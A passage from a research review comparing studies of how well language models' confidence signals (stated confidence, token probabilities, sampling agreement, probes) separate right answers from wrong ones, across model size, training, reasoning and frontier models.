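The number of options may also explain a result that puzzled Plaut and colleagues. AUROC averaged only 0.58 on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and 0.68 on HellaSwag, where it picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 59% and 58%, so they concluded that WinoGrande was not harder in general and suggested that its questions trick models. But WinoGrande has two options and HellaSwag has four. Under the guessing model without misbeliefs, 59% accuracy on WinoGrande means knowing about 19% of the answers, while 58% on HellaSwag means knowing about 44%. The five least accurate models on WinoGrande were right between 50% and 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and their AUROCs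 were between 0.50 and 0.56. GPT-4 Turbo was right 84% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.78.

The trend may level off among the most accurate models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than Llama 3 70B (95.7% against 92.3%) but had a slightly lower AUROC (0.889 against 0.897). Both AUROCs are high, so both models' wrong answers usually had lower confidence than their correct ones.

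Plaut and colleagues also measured how much the signal helped when models could abstain. A correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned none, and a wrong answer lost two. They set each model's threshold for abstaining using 20 questions with known answers.

| Model | Score per 100 questions, answering all | Score with abstention | Share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −112.9 | −2.7 | 95% |
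| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 65.2 | 10% |

Falcon 7B improved the most, but only because it stopped answering. Even with its signal, it scored below 0, the score for refusing every question. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained much more than GPT-4 Turbo because it had more errors to avoid, but it still scored far lower.

### Whether size helps depends on the signal

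*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares three confidence signals across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, which was the first signal. The second, based on token probabilities, was the length-adjusted probability of the whole response. For the third, a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, read the response and rated how certain its wording sounded.

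The 80 models include Qwen3, an open-weight series from Alibaba. Its models of different sizes were trained similarly, so comparing them tests the effect of size more cleanly than comparing unrelated models. For Qwen3, Tao and colleagues also measured sampling agreement, which is the share of ten further responses that gave the same answer. The table shows AUROC for the versions trained to follow instructions, with reasoning switched off.

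| Parameters | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Hedging in the wording | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 1.7B | 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 4B | 53% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 8B | 59% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 14B | 63% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 32B | 70% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Sampling agreement improved across nearly the whole range of model sizes. Stated confidence improved up to 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Token probability generally improved, but fell back to 0.57 at 8 billion. The hedging signal got slightly worse as models grew. A study that used only one of these signals could have concluded that size helps, stops helping early, or does slight harm.

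The high hedging scores of the smallest models are misleading. Tao and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the instructions, and that the judging model tended to rate such responses as low confidence. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the ratings separated right from wrong answers well even though the small models were not expressing doubt. An operator could still use the ratings to flag wrong answers, but a simple check of the response's format might work as well, and the ratings would become less useful as models got better at following instructions.

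Plaut and colleagues had run into the same problem with Falcon 7B. At first, many of its responses were just a full stop, which made its errors very easy to detect. They fixed the responses by removing a line break from the end of the prompt, and the model's AUROC ended up near chance.

Discarded responses also make these results less certain. Tao and colleagues dropped every response from which they couldn't extract both an answer and a confidence, an average of 17%. For Qwen3-0.6B, this removed as many as 5,000 of about 12,000 responses. The smallest models' results therefore cover only the questions on which they produced a usable response.

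### Training can change the signal without changing accuracy

Tao and colleagues also compared three variants of Qwen3: the base model, which was trained only to continue text; the instruct model, which was trained further to follow instructions; and the instruct model with its reasoning mode on.

The comparison between base and instruct models is clearest at 4 billion parameters, where their accuracies were almost identical, at 52.6% and 52.9%. The further training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.64 to 0.69, and that of token probability from 0.57 to 0.65. These gains can't be due to knowing more answers. At 0.6 billion parameters, the token-probability signal did not improve.

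Tao and colleagues report that this training improved both calibration and ranking for all three signals, but their detailed results show worse calibration for token probability. Its calibration error was higher in the instruct model than in the base model at all six sizes with a base version. At 4 billion parameters, for example, it rose from 0.32 to 0.42. The calibration of stated confidence did improve at all six sizes. The token-probability result fits the view of Plaut and colleagues that such training distorts a model's probabilities but leaves much of the information in them.

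Reasoning mode raised AUROC further. At 4 billion parameters, AUROC reached 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.81 for token probability. Tao and colleagues say that reasoning improves uncertainty estimates without needing higher accuracy, but accuracy also rose here, from 53% to 77%, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning on confidence from its effect on the answers.

With reasoning on, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.52 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.78 at 4 billion, then fell to 0.73 at 32 billion, while accuracy rose from 42% to 77% to 84%. The guessing model produces this rise and fall in AUROC when confident errors make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, but Tao and colleagues did not test whether that was the cause. The AUROC of the token-probability signal stayed close to 0.8 from 4 billion parameters upwards.

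Tao and colleagues conclude from the full set of models that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good signal. Their main example, Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode, is weak evidence for this. They say it has some of the best signals but only moderate accuracy, 67%, yet their full results give its accuracy as 88%, among the highest in the study. The lower figure may count unusable responses as wrong, but they don't explain the difference. Phi-4-reasoning, an open-weight model from Microsoft, is better evidence. It was right on 91.5% of the responses they scored, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.58. Dropped responses may have inflated that accuracy too, since reasoning models often ran out of space before answering.

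### Accuracy has more effect on coverage than on ranking

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models that answer questions about images. The models came from two families, with two generations per family and three sizes per generation, from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The expected answers ranged from a single letter to several sentences.

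For ranking answers, the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice among good methods. The best methods from three families had AUROCs of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.74 when averaged over the models, a spread of 0.07. Averaged over those three methods, the models' AUROCs ran from 0.67 to 0.75, a spread of 0.08. Seifi and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters more than the choice of model, but the wider range across all methods, from 0.59 to 0.74, includes several poor ones.

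Coverage differed much more between models. Seifi and colleagues measured it as the share of questions a system could answer while keeping errors to 20% of its answers. Averaged over the same three methods, coverage ranged from 20% for the worst model to 61% for the best. The methods differed by only 10 percentage points. The models' accuracies ranged from 48% to 71%, and a more accurate model has fewer errors to filter out.

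Coverage, the share of questions a system answers, would depend on the model's accuracy even with a perfect uncertainty signal. Such a signal would let the system give all its correct answers, plus as many wrong ones as the error limit allows. With accuracy a and an error limit r, coverage would be a/(1 − r). Accuracy on long answers averaged 56%, so a perfect signal would allow 70% coverage with a 20% limit, while the best single method reached 36%. On short answers, a perfect signal would allow 78% coverage, and the best single method reached 51%. Better signals could therefore add a lot of coverage, but a model with 48% accuracy could not exceed 60% at the same limit.

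Only one of the three methods, self-evaluation, improved clearly with model size. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its own answer is true, and average AUROC rose from 0.66 at 2 billion parameters to 0.71 at 7–8 billion and 0.75 at 26–72 billion. AUROC stayed between 0.73 and 0.75 for a method that samples ten answers and measures how far they support one another in meaning. It stayed at 0.67 or 0.68 for token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

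One plausible reason for the difference is that self-evaluation gives the model a second task, checking its answer, and a larger model may be better at this for the same reasons it is better at producing answers. Among the largest models, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.76 on long answers, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for the sampling methods, and required far less computation.

Asking models to state their confidence as a number did not bring the same benefit. About 81% of the readable confidence statements gave the highest possible value, whether or not the answer was right, and Seifi and colleagues found that larger models did not solve this. However, larger and newer models replied "UNKNOWN" more reliably when told to do so if unsure. Whether a larger model appears better at identifying its own errors can therefore depend on how the operator asks about its confidence.

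### Studies that find little benefit from size or accuracy

If larger models represent their own uncertainty better, a probe trained on their internal states should predict their errors better. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained such probes on open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 16 datasets covering facts, science, mathematics and programming. Each probe read the model's internal state at one layer (processing step) and predicted whether the model's answer would be right.

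They found little effect of size. With the best layer for each dataset, the probes' predictions were right 67.4% of the time on average for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 68.0% for 3 billion and 68.7% for 8 billion. These figures are accuracies, not AUROCs, so they depend on the probe's cutoff between "right" and "wrong" and can depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. They can't be compared directly with the other studies' figures. The range of sizes is also narrow, and the largest Llama model is smaller than many of the models Tao and colleagues tested.

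Cohen and colleagues report that instruction training improved the probes more than size did. It raised the same best-layer average from 68.7% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, but not for Qwen3-14B, where the average went from 72.3% to 72.0%. Probes transferred fairly well among the mathematics datasets, but otherwise a probe trained on one dataset often did little better than chance on another. This makes it hard to argue that models have a single internal sense of uncertainty that grows with model size.

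Cacioli found signs of the opposite pattern. On TriviaQA, the least accurate of the four models tested, Llama-3-Base, had the most informative confidence, and the most accurate, Gemma-2-Instruct, had the least informative. The study covered 224,000 trials (8,000 questions put to each model at seven temperatures), but having only four models limits what it can show about how models differ.

In earlier versions of the paper, ranking the models by accuracy gave exactly the opposite order to ranking them by how informative their confidence was, a rank correlation of −1.00. The faulty marking program had penalised Mistral most, because Mistral gave the longest answers. Once Cacioli corrected the program, Mistral was no longer the least accurate model, and it fell from first to third for informative confidence. The rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. Cacioli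 withdrew the claim that accuracy and informative confidence move in opposite directions.

Even the remaining −0.80 is weak evidence, because four models in random order would give a rank correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. The paper also describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both datasets, but in its table Mistral is lower on Natural Questions, at 0.085 against 0.108 for Gemma-2.

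The correction was also incomplete. When Cacioli had people check a sample of answers from seven models, 18.4% of those the improved program still rejected were correct, and this share varied between models by a factor of 2.4. These marking errors can make confidence look better or worse than it is. If a program tends to reject long answers, and a model's token probabilities also differ between long and short answers, those probabilities will partly predict how the program marks an answer instead of whether it is right.

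The study still gives an example of a less accurate model being the better choice when half the questions can be left unanswered. Gemma-2 answered 62.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and Llama-3-Instruct 58.4%. When each model kept only the more confident half of its answers, accuracy rose to 80.1% for Gemma-2 and 82.8% for Llama-3-Instruct.

A signal taken from the text of a model's reasoning also showed no consistent effect of size. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) measured how often models were right when their reasoning contained no hedging words such as "maybe" or "perhaps". These answers were right 96.1% of the time for gpt-oss-20b and 96.6% for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model reasoned without hedging on 30% of questions and the larger on 26%. In the Qwen3 series, this share rose with size, from 4% at 4 billion parameters to 10% at 14 billion. Accuracy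 on those questions was 90% and 96% respectively, but the 90% is based on only 31 answers.

### Which disagreements can be explained

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of accuracy in each study. Plaut and colleagues tested models whose accuracy ran from near chance to 87%, wide enough for a trend to stand out from the differences between individual models. Cacioli's models ranged only from 48% to 63% on TriviaQA. Plaut and colleagues' data also show no trend over a similar range, so the two studies conflict less than their headline correlations suggest.

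Question format probably matters too. The clearest link between accuracy and AUROC appeared in tests with mostly four or two options, where weak models make many lucky guesses. Cacioli used free answers, where guesses rarely succeed, and found no consistent link. But the two studies also used different models and datasets. None of these studies gave the same models the same questions with and without options, which would be a much better test.

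Lucky guesses can't explain every improvement with size. A blind guess among ten options is right only a tenth of the time. Accuracy rose from 53% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 70% for the one with 32 billion. In the guessing model without misbeliefs, that rise in accuracy would increase the AUROC of a perfect signal by less than 0.03. The AUROC of sampling agreement increased by 0.08, so the larger model's signal itself seems to have been better, at least on the responses that Tao and colleagues kept.

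Tao and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers became more useful as models grew, but Seifi and colleagues found almost no change in a similar signal. The range of accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the image models' accuracy ran from 48% to 71%, close to the range for the Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The studies also differed in whether questions included images, how long the answers were and how they measured agreement. Seifi and colleagues compared short and long answers to the same questions, and two measures of agreement on the same samples, but they did not run a matched comparison with text-only models, so the cause of the conflicting results remains unknown.

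## How well do frontier models know when they are right?

Most of the models in those comparisons were open-weight. Researchers have also measured frontier models' confidence, nearly always by asking the models to state it. The tasks range from exams on which the models make almost no mistakes to open mathematical problems they rarely solve.

### Few errors and a coarse scale

The newest model in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. In October 2026, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, gave it 172 multiple-choice questions from Spain's exams for entry to specialist medical training. GPT-6 Sol stated a probability for every option and got 171 questions right. AUROC is not useful here because it depends entirely on the model's confidence in its single wrong answer. The confidence still looked sensible, since all 170 answers given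 a probability of at least 0.90 were right. The error was one of the two answers below 0.90, and it may be due to a 2011–2012 answer key that no longer reflects current practice.

A larger study recorded more model errors, though still not many. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) compared 20 models on 524 items covering skills such as learning, attention and social reasoning. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were current in early 2026, and some small open-weight models. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. Together, these choices give four levels of confidence, from "withdraw, no bet" to "keep, bet".

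Cacioli first screened the models for response patterns that would make their confidence uninformative. A model could fail, for example, by keeping nearly all its wrong answers or by withdrawing right answers more often than wrong ones. Fourteen models passed, three failed and three had unclear results. The table shows nine of the 20, with error counts calculated from each model's accuracy.

| Model | Screen | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident 80% |
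|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | passed | 92.7% | 38 | 0.717 | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | passed | 88.5% | 60 | 0.651 | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | passed | 92.4% | 40 | 0.646 | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | passed | 93.7% | 33 | 0.617 | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | passed | 92.6% | 39 | 0.561 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | passed | 95.0% | 26 | 0.539 | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | failed | 94.3% | 30 | 0.522 | 95.0% |
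| Qwen 80B Think | failed | 92.6% | 39 | 0.518 | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | failed | 85.3% | 77 | 0.031 | 81.7% |

The 14 models that passed had a mean AUROC of 0.624, and the most accurate of them, Gemini 3 Flash, had the lowest, 0.539. This resembles the fall in AUROC that the guessing model predicts when most remaining errors are confident. But the pattern across the 14 models is weak. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is −0.45, and chance would produce a value at least that far from zero about 11% of the time.

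The low values are also partly due to the confidence scale. Suppose a model has only two levels of confidence, "keep" and "withdraw", like the high and low signals in the guessing model. If it keeps 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, its AUROC is 0.625, about the average here. Its confidence may have varied among the answers it kept, but a two-level scale can't record that variation. The result is also fragile because there are few errors. If Gemini 3 Flash had put one of its 26 wrong answers at the bottom level instead of the top, its AUROC would have risen by about 0.02.

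Cacioli argues that the scale is the main limit among the models that passed, because those that kept more answers had lower AUROC (a rank correlation of −0.80). However, that correlation uses the share of wrong answers that a model kept, and keeping more wrong answers lowers AUROC almost by definition. The correlation would be much the same if the models hadn't noticed their errors, so it doesn't show whether the limit is a coarse scale or poor self-knowledge.

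Even a modest AUROC can be useful. Discarding the fifth of answers with the lowest confidence cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 7.3% to 3.4%, but cut Gemini 3 Flash's only from 5.0% to 4.6%. Sonnet's signal was also uneven across the test, with an AUROC of 0.965 on items testing executive function and 0.485 on those testing prospective regulation, in which the model decides beforehand whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. But Sonnet made only 38 errors across the test's six parts, so each of these AUROCs is probably based on only a few mistakes.

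### DeepSeek-R1's reversed answers

The uncertainty signal from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, had an AUROC of 0.031. The model withdrew 423 of its 447 right answers and kept 71 of its 77 wrong ones. Keeping only the most confident 10% of its answers would have given an accuracy of 11%. A signal with no information about the model's errors would score about 0.5. If DeepSeek-R1's signal is reversed, its AUROC is 0.97, far better than any other model's.

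So the odd result probably isn't a simple failure of self-knowledge, and the question format is an obvious possible cause. In a companion study, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli found that R1 withdrew 37% of its right answers while also betting that they were correct. Misunderstanding the word "withdraw" might explain this, but it wouldn't explain why R1 withdrew about another 58% of its right answers without betting on them.

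The results for the separate parts of the test suggest another explanation for the reversal. Cacioli reports an AUROC for R1 on only two of the six parts, 0.504 on metacognition and 0.000 on prospective regulation. AUROC is undefined when a model makes no errors, so R1 may have made none in the other four parts. If so, the reversal would come largely from R1 answering the keep-or-withdraw question differently in the prospective part, which uses a different procedure. It would then be weak evidence about how well R1 can tell a right answer from a wrong one of the same kind.

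Rewording the choices and running the test again would help settle this. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), which introduced the 524 items, gave each item to each model only once. It also warns that the choice between keeping and withdrawing an answer may measure a model's response style as much as its ability to monitor itself. An operator should therefore check the direction of a signal on answers already marked right or wrong before using it. R1's score is poor evidence that reasoning models in general tend to withdraw right answers, because the only other model in the study trained specifically for reasoning, Qwen 80B Think, kept 99% of its answers.

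### GPT-6 Sol on harder medical questions

Harder questions leave more errors to detect. Madrid-García and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Sol descriptions of patients with rheumatic diseases, many of them rare, and asked it to choose among 5 to 18 diagnoses. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) had tested the same model in September on three larger sets: medical exam questions (MetaMedQA), difficult published cases (DiagnosisArena), and research questions to answer from a paper's abstract (PubMedQA). The table shows the results with reasoning set to medium.

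| Task | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Share stated at 0.90 or above | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatology cases | 52 | 76.9% | 0.872 | 44% | 100% |
| MetaMedQA | 1,373 | 82.7% | 0.801 | 93% | 86% |
| DiagnosisArena | 915 | 82.4% | 0.768 | 71% | 91% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 78.2% | 0.732 | 74% | 86% |

These AUROCs are well above chance and higher than any in Cacioli's study. The highest is also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.96, because the model made only 12 errors on the 52 cases. Accuracy alone probably doesn't fully explain GPT-6 Sol's advantage over small open-weight models. Gemma 4 12B, run on a local machine without reasoning, got 81% to 83% of the Spanish exam questions right, about the same accuracy as GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA and DiagnosisArena, but Gemma's stated probabilities on the exam had an AUROC of at most 0.61. This isn't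 a controlled comparison, because the questions differ, but the gap is large.

A threshold that worked for GPT-6 Sol on one task did not work on another. Accepting every answer with a stated probability of 0.90 or more would have let through no errors on the rheumatology cases, 9% on DiagnosisArena and 14% on MetaMedQA.

About 148 of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors on MetaMedQA were on questions where the right choice is "I don't know or cannot answer". The set includes 162 of these questions, some of them about an organ that doesn't exist, and the model chose that option only 8.6% of the time. It was right on about 93% of the other questions. It gave 180 of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.90. At least 91 of those must have been on questions it should have declined, since it made only 89 errors elsewhere.

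The rheumatology figures exclude another 18 cases that showed a similar weakness. In these cases, the correct diagnosis wasn't on the list. Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above", but GPT-6 Sol never chose it. The model could rank its answers well when one of them was correct, but it seldom recognised when none of the listed diagnoses was correct.

Reasoning made no consistent difference to the signal. With reasoning off, AUROC was higher on MetaMedQA (0.818) and PubMedQA (0.786) but lower on DiagnosisArena (0.728). Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also requested token probabilities in that mode but received incomplete results. When a question has fixed options, OpenAI's Decisions API can instead return a probability for each one without generating any text. Used this way, GPT-6 Luna got only 63.5% of the rheumatology cases right but had an AUROC of 0.876, about the same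 as GPT-6 Sol's.

### Confidence of 90% or more on almost everything

Other frontier models use so little of the confidence scale that a threshold barely separates their answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, with three attempts per question. The models worked as agents, using software tools to open and search the files. In the "clean" condition they had only the documents they needed, and in the "buried" condition the whole collection. Each model gave its answer with a confidence from 0 to 100.

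In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 on all 123 runs and was right on 83% of them. Its average confidence was 98.5. Sánchez reports accuracy within four bands of confidence (below 60, 60–79, 80–89 and 90–100), which is enough to calculate a rough AUROC for each model:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean AUROC | Buried accuracy | Buried AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
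| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 0.50 | 79% | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 0.72 | 78% | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89% | 0.65 | 80% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87% | 0.81 | 74% | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.50 | 67% | 0.66 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.60 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have a value of 0.50 because all their clean answers fall in the top confidence band, so the bands cannot rank right answers above wrong ones. Either model might still have given 99 to right answers and 95 to wrong ones, but the published bands would not show it.

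Accuracy explains little of the variation in AUROC. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max were within about four points of each other in accuracy in the clean condition, but their AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.81. For five of the six models, AUROC rose when the evidence was harder to find, even though accuracy fell. The models reported much lower confidence on some of the harder runs, and most of those answers were wrong. All ten of Qwen3.8-Max's answers with confidence below 60 were wrong, as were all nine of Gemini's below 80. An agent may be better at recognizing that it hasn't found a document than that it has misread one, but the study wasn't designed to separate those two kinds of error.

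Marking errors make these figures less certain. The marking program could reject a right answer because of its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", and so count a confident right answer as a confident error. Under the original marking, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the buried condition had a confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional re-marking lowered the share to about 50%. The three runs of each question are also not independent, so the 123 runs provide less evidence than 123 independent runs would.

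### Model size, reasoning effort and newer releases

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated confidence of frontier models using 200 four-option questions written for the test and kept private. A quarter are about physical situations, a quarter are calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest ask about things only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered each question three times.

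The study reports the Brier score, on which lower is better, but not AUROC. Accuracy affects the Brier score, so comparing models requires a baseline. A model that is right 76% of the time and always gives 76% as its confidence would score 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18 without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The last column below shows how much each model improved on the baseline calculated this way from its own accuracy.

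| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 25% |
| GPT-5, standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 35% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 34% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 36% |
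| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models and more reasoning both give better confidence. On the raw Brier score, the larger model does win within each generation of Claude and Gemini. But the small GPT-5 Nano improved on its baseline as much as the full GPT-5 did. Nano failed to give a usable answer to about 19% of the questions, so even this comparison is not clean. More reasoning helped between low and standard effort. Between standard and high, the Brier score got slightly worse, by less than it varied from run to run.

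Newer models did not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score in the study, behind both Gemini 2.5 models, and would have done better by stating the same confidence every time. The Claude models improved with every release, both in the Opus line shown here and in the Sonnet line. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, almost level with the best models.

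Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench but failed Cacioli's screen, where it kept 29 of its 30 wrong answers. ConfidenceBench had it rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and included far more questions that it couldn't answer. Either difference could explain the different results, so what one test shows about a model's self-knowledge may not hold on another. ConfidenceBench is probably also easier than most tests, because a model can lower its confidence on all the unknowable questions without being able to spot its errors on questions it thinks it can answer.

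### Predicting success before attempting the task

An agent often has to decide whether to start a task, so it needs to estimate its chance of success before it has an answer to inspect. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks. The models then attempted the tasks separately. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now about a year old. Reasoning was off in this experiment because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its prediction.

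Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. General capability made no clear difference in the Llama and GPT families. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC. Claude models also improved on ConfidenceBench, which uses a different kind of task. But the Claude family started from a low AUROC, and most of its models still scored below several Llama and GPT models.

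In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The model could decline any contract and could see how its earlier ones had turned out. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from experience to be more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Yet Sonnet's AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, so it had not become better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. Being selective raises profits only if the model's ranking of tasks already contains some information, since turning down contracts at random would still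 have left an average profit of zero. Across all the models, decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they stated, and the losses came from stating probabilities that were too high.

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real problems in existing software. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could take up to 70 actions per task and estimated their probability of success after each one. For most models, these forecasts did not get better as the work progressed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than at the first step.

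The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in a task and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap between the two opened early and later closed. Several Sonnet models' AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the finished work. An operator who wants to stop failing agents early may therefore get more from a Sonnet model's confidence near the start of a task than towards the end. Reasoning models were no less overconfident than the others and no better at ranking the tasks they would solve above those they would fail.

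### Forecasts on problems the model mostly fails

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case of open problems in mathematics. At their request, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each a probability on August 12, 2026, and worked on them until September 1. Eight turned out to have been solved already. Another five had faulty or unclear statements, including two that the model "solved" only by exploiting a missing condition. It settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Some of the proofs take standard geometric results as given, because Lean's library doesn't yet contain them.

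| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. But AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts still seem to have ranked the problems usefully. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). Someone who could attempt only some of the problems would have done better to start with the highest forecasts, though most attempts would still have failed.

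There are only nine successes, and they are not all independent. Two rest on one shared argument and three on another. Counting each group as one success would leave six, and AUROC calculated from the bands in the table would be between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on which forecast represented each group. Khaitan and colleagues also accounted for this dependence by resampling groups of related problems together, using the 92 problems that were still open when the model made its forecasts. Their 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from chance.

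The cut-off kept every forecast at or above 50%, so a success rate of 10% guaranteed a gap of at least 40 points. The overconfidence is real, because the model had chosen these problems as ones it could probably solve, but its exact size partly reflects the instructions. The cut-off probably also made ranking harder, because it removed the problems the model rated hopeless, which might have been the easiest to place below the ones it solved. The AUROC could therefore be higher than 0.714 on an ordinary mixture of open problems. But because the model picked the problems, the result may not apply to a list that a mathematician had drawn up.

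A more awkward complication is that Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much effort the model put into each problem. If it tried harder on problems it had given a high chance of success, its forecasts would have helped cause the successes it predicted.

These results bear on the claim that confidence is near chance at separating right answers from wrong ones wherever a model mostly fails. The guessing model gives no reason to expect that here, because a blind guess almost never proves a conjecture, so there are few lucky successes to make confidence less predictive. An AUROC of 0.714 at a 10% success rate appears to contradict the claim, but its interval includes 0.5, so the result is too uncertain to refute the claim by itself.

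The medical results suggest a different reason to doubt that a low success rate is the main cause of uninformative confidence. Qwen3-8B got only 31% of the rheumatology cases right, and Madrid-García and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.62 for the two local models on that task. But random guessing would get about 10% of those cases right, and under the guessing model a perfect signal could still have reached an AUROC of about 0.88. On the Spanish exam, Qwen3-8B got about two-thirds of the questions right, and its AUROC was still no higher than 0.61. Its confidence was nearly useless on both tasks, so the low success rate on the rheumatology cases can't be the main cause.

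## Do the best methods on open-weight models stay the best on frontier models?

Most of the evidence on frontier models concerns one method, stated confidence. An operator can't tell from it whether another method would have ranked the same answers better, or whether to use whatever works best on open-weight models. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, applying the same methods to both kinds of model. Their benchmark, ARGUS, covers one step in a computer-use agent's work. Given a screenshot and an instruction, the model must name the point on the screen to click, which is correct if it falls inside the box around the target.

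### How ARGUS compares methods

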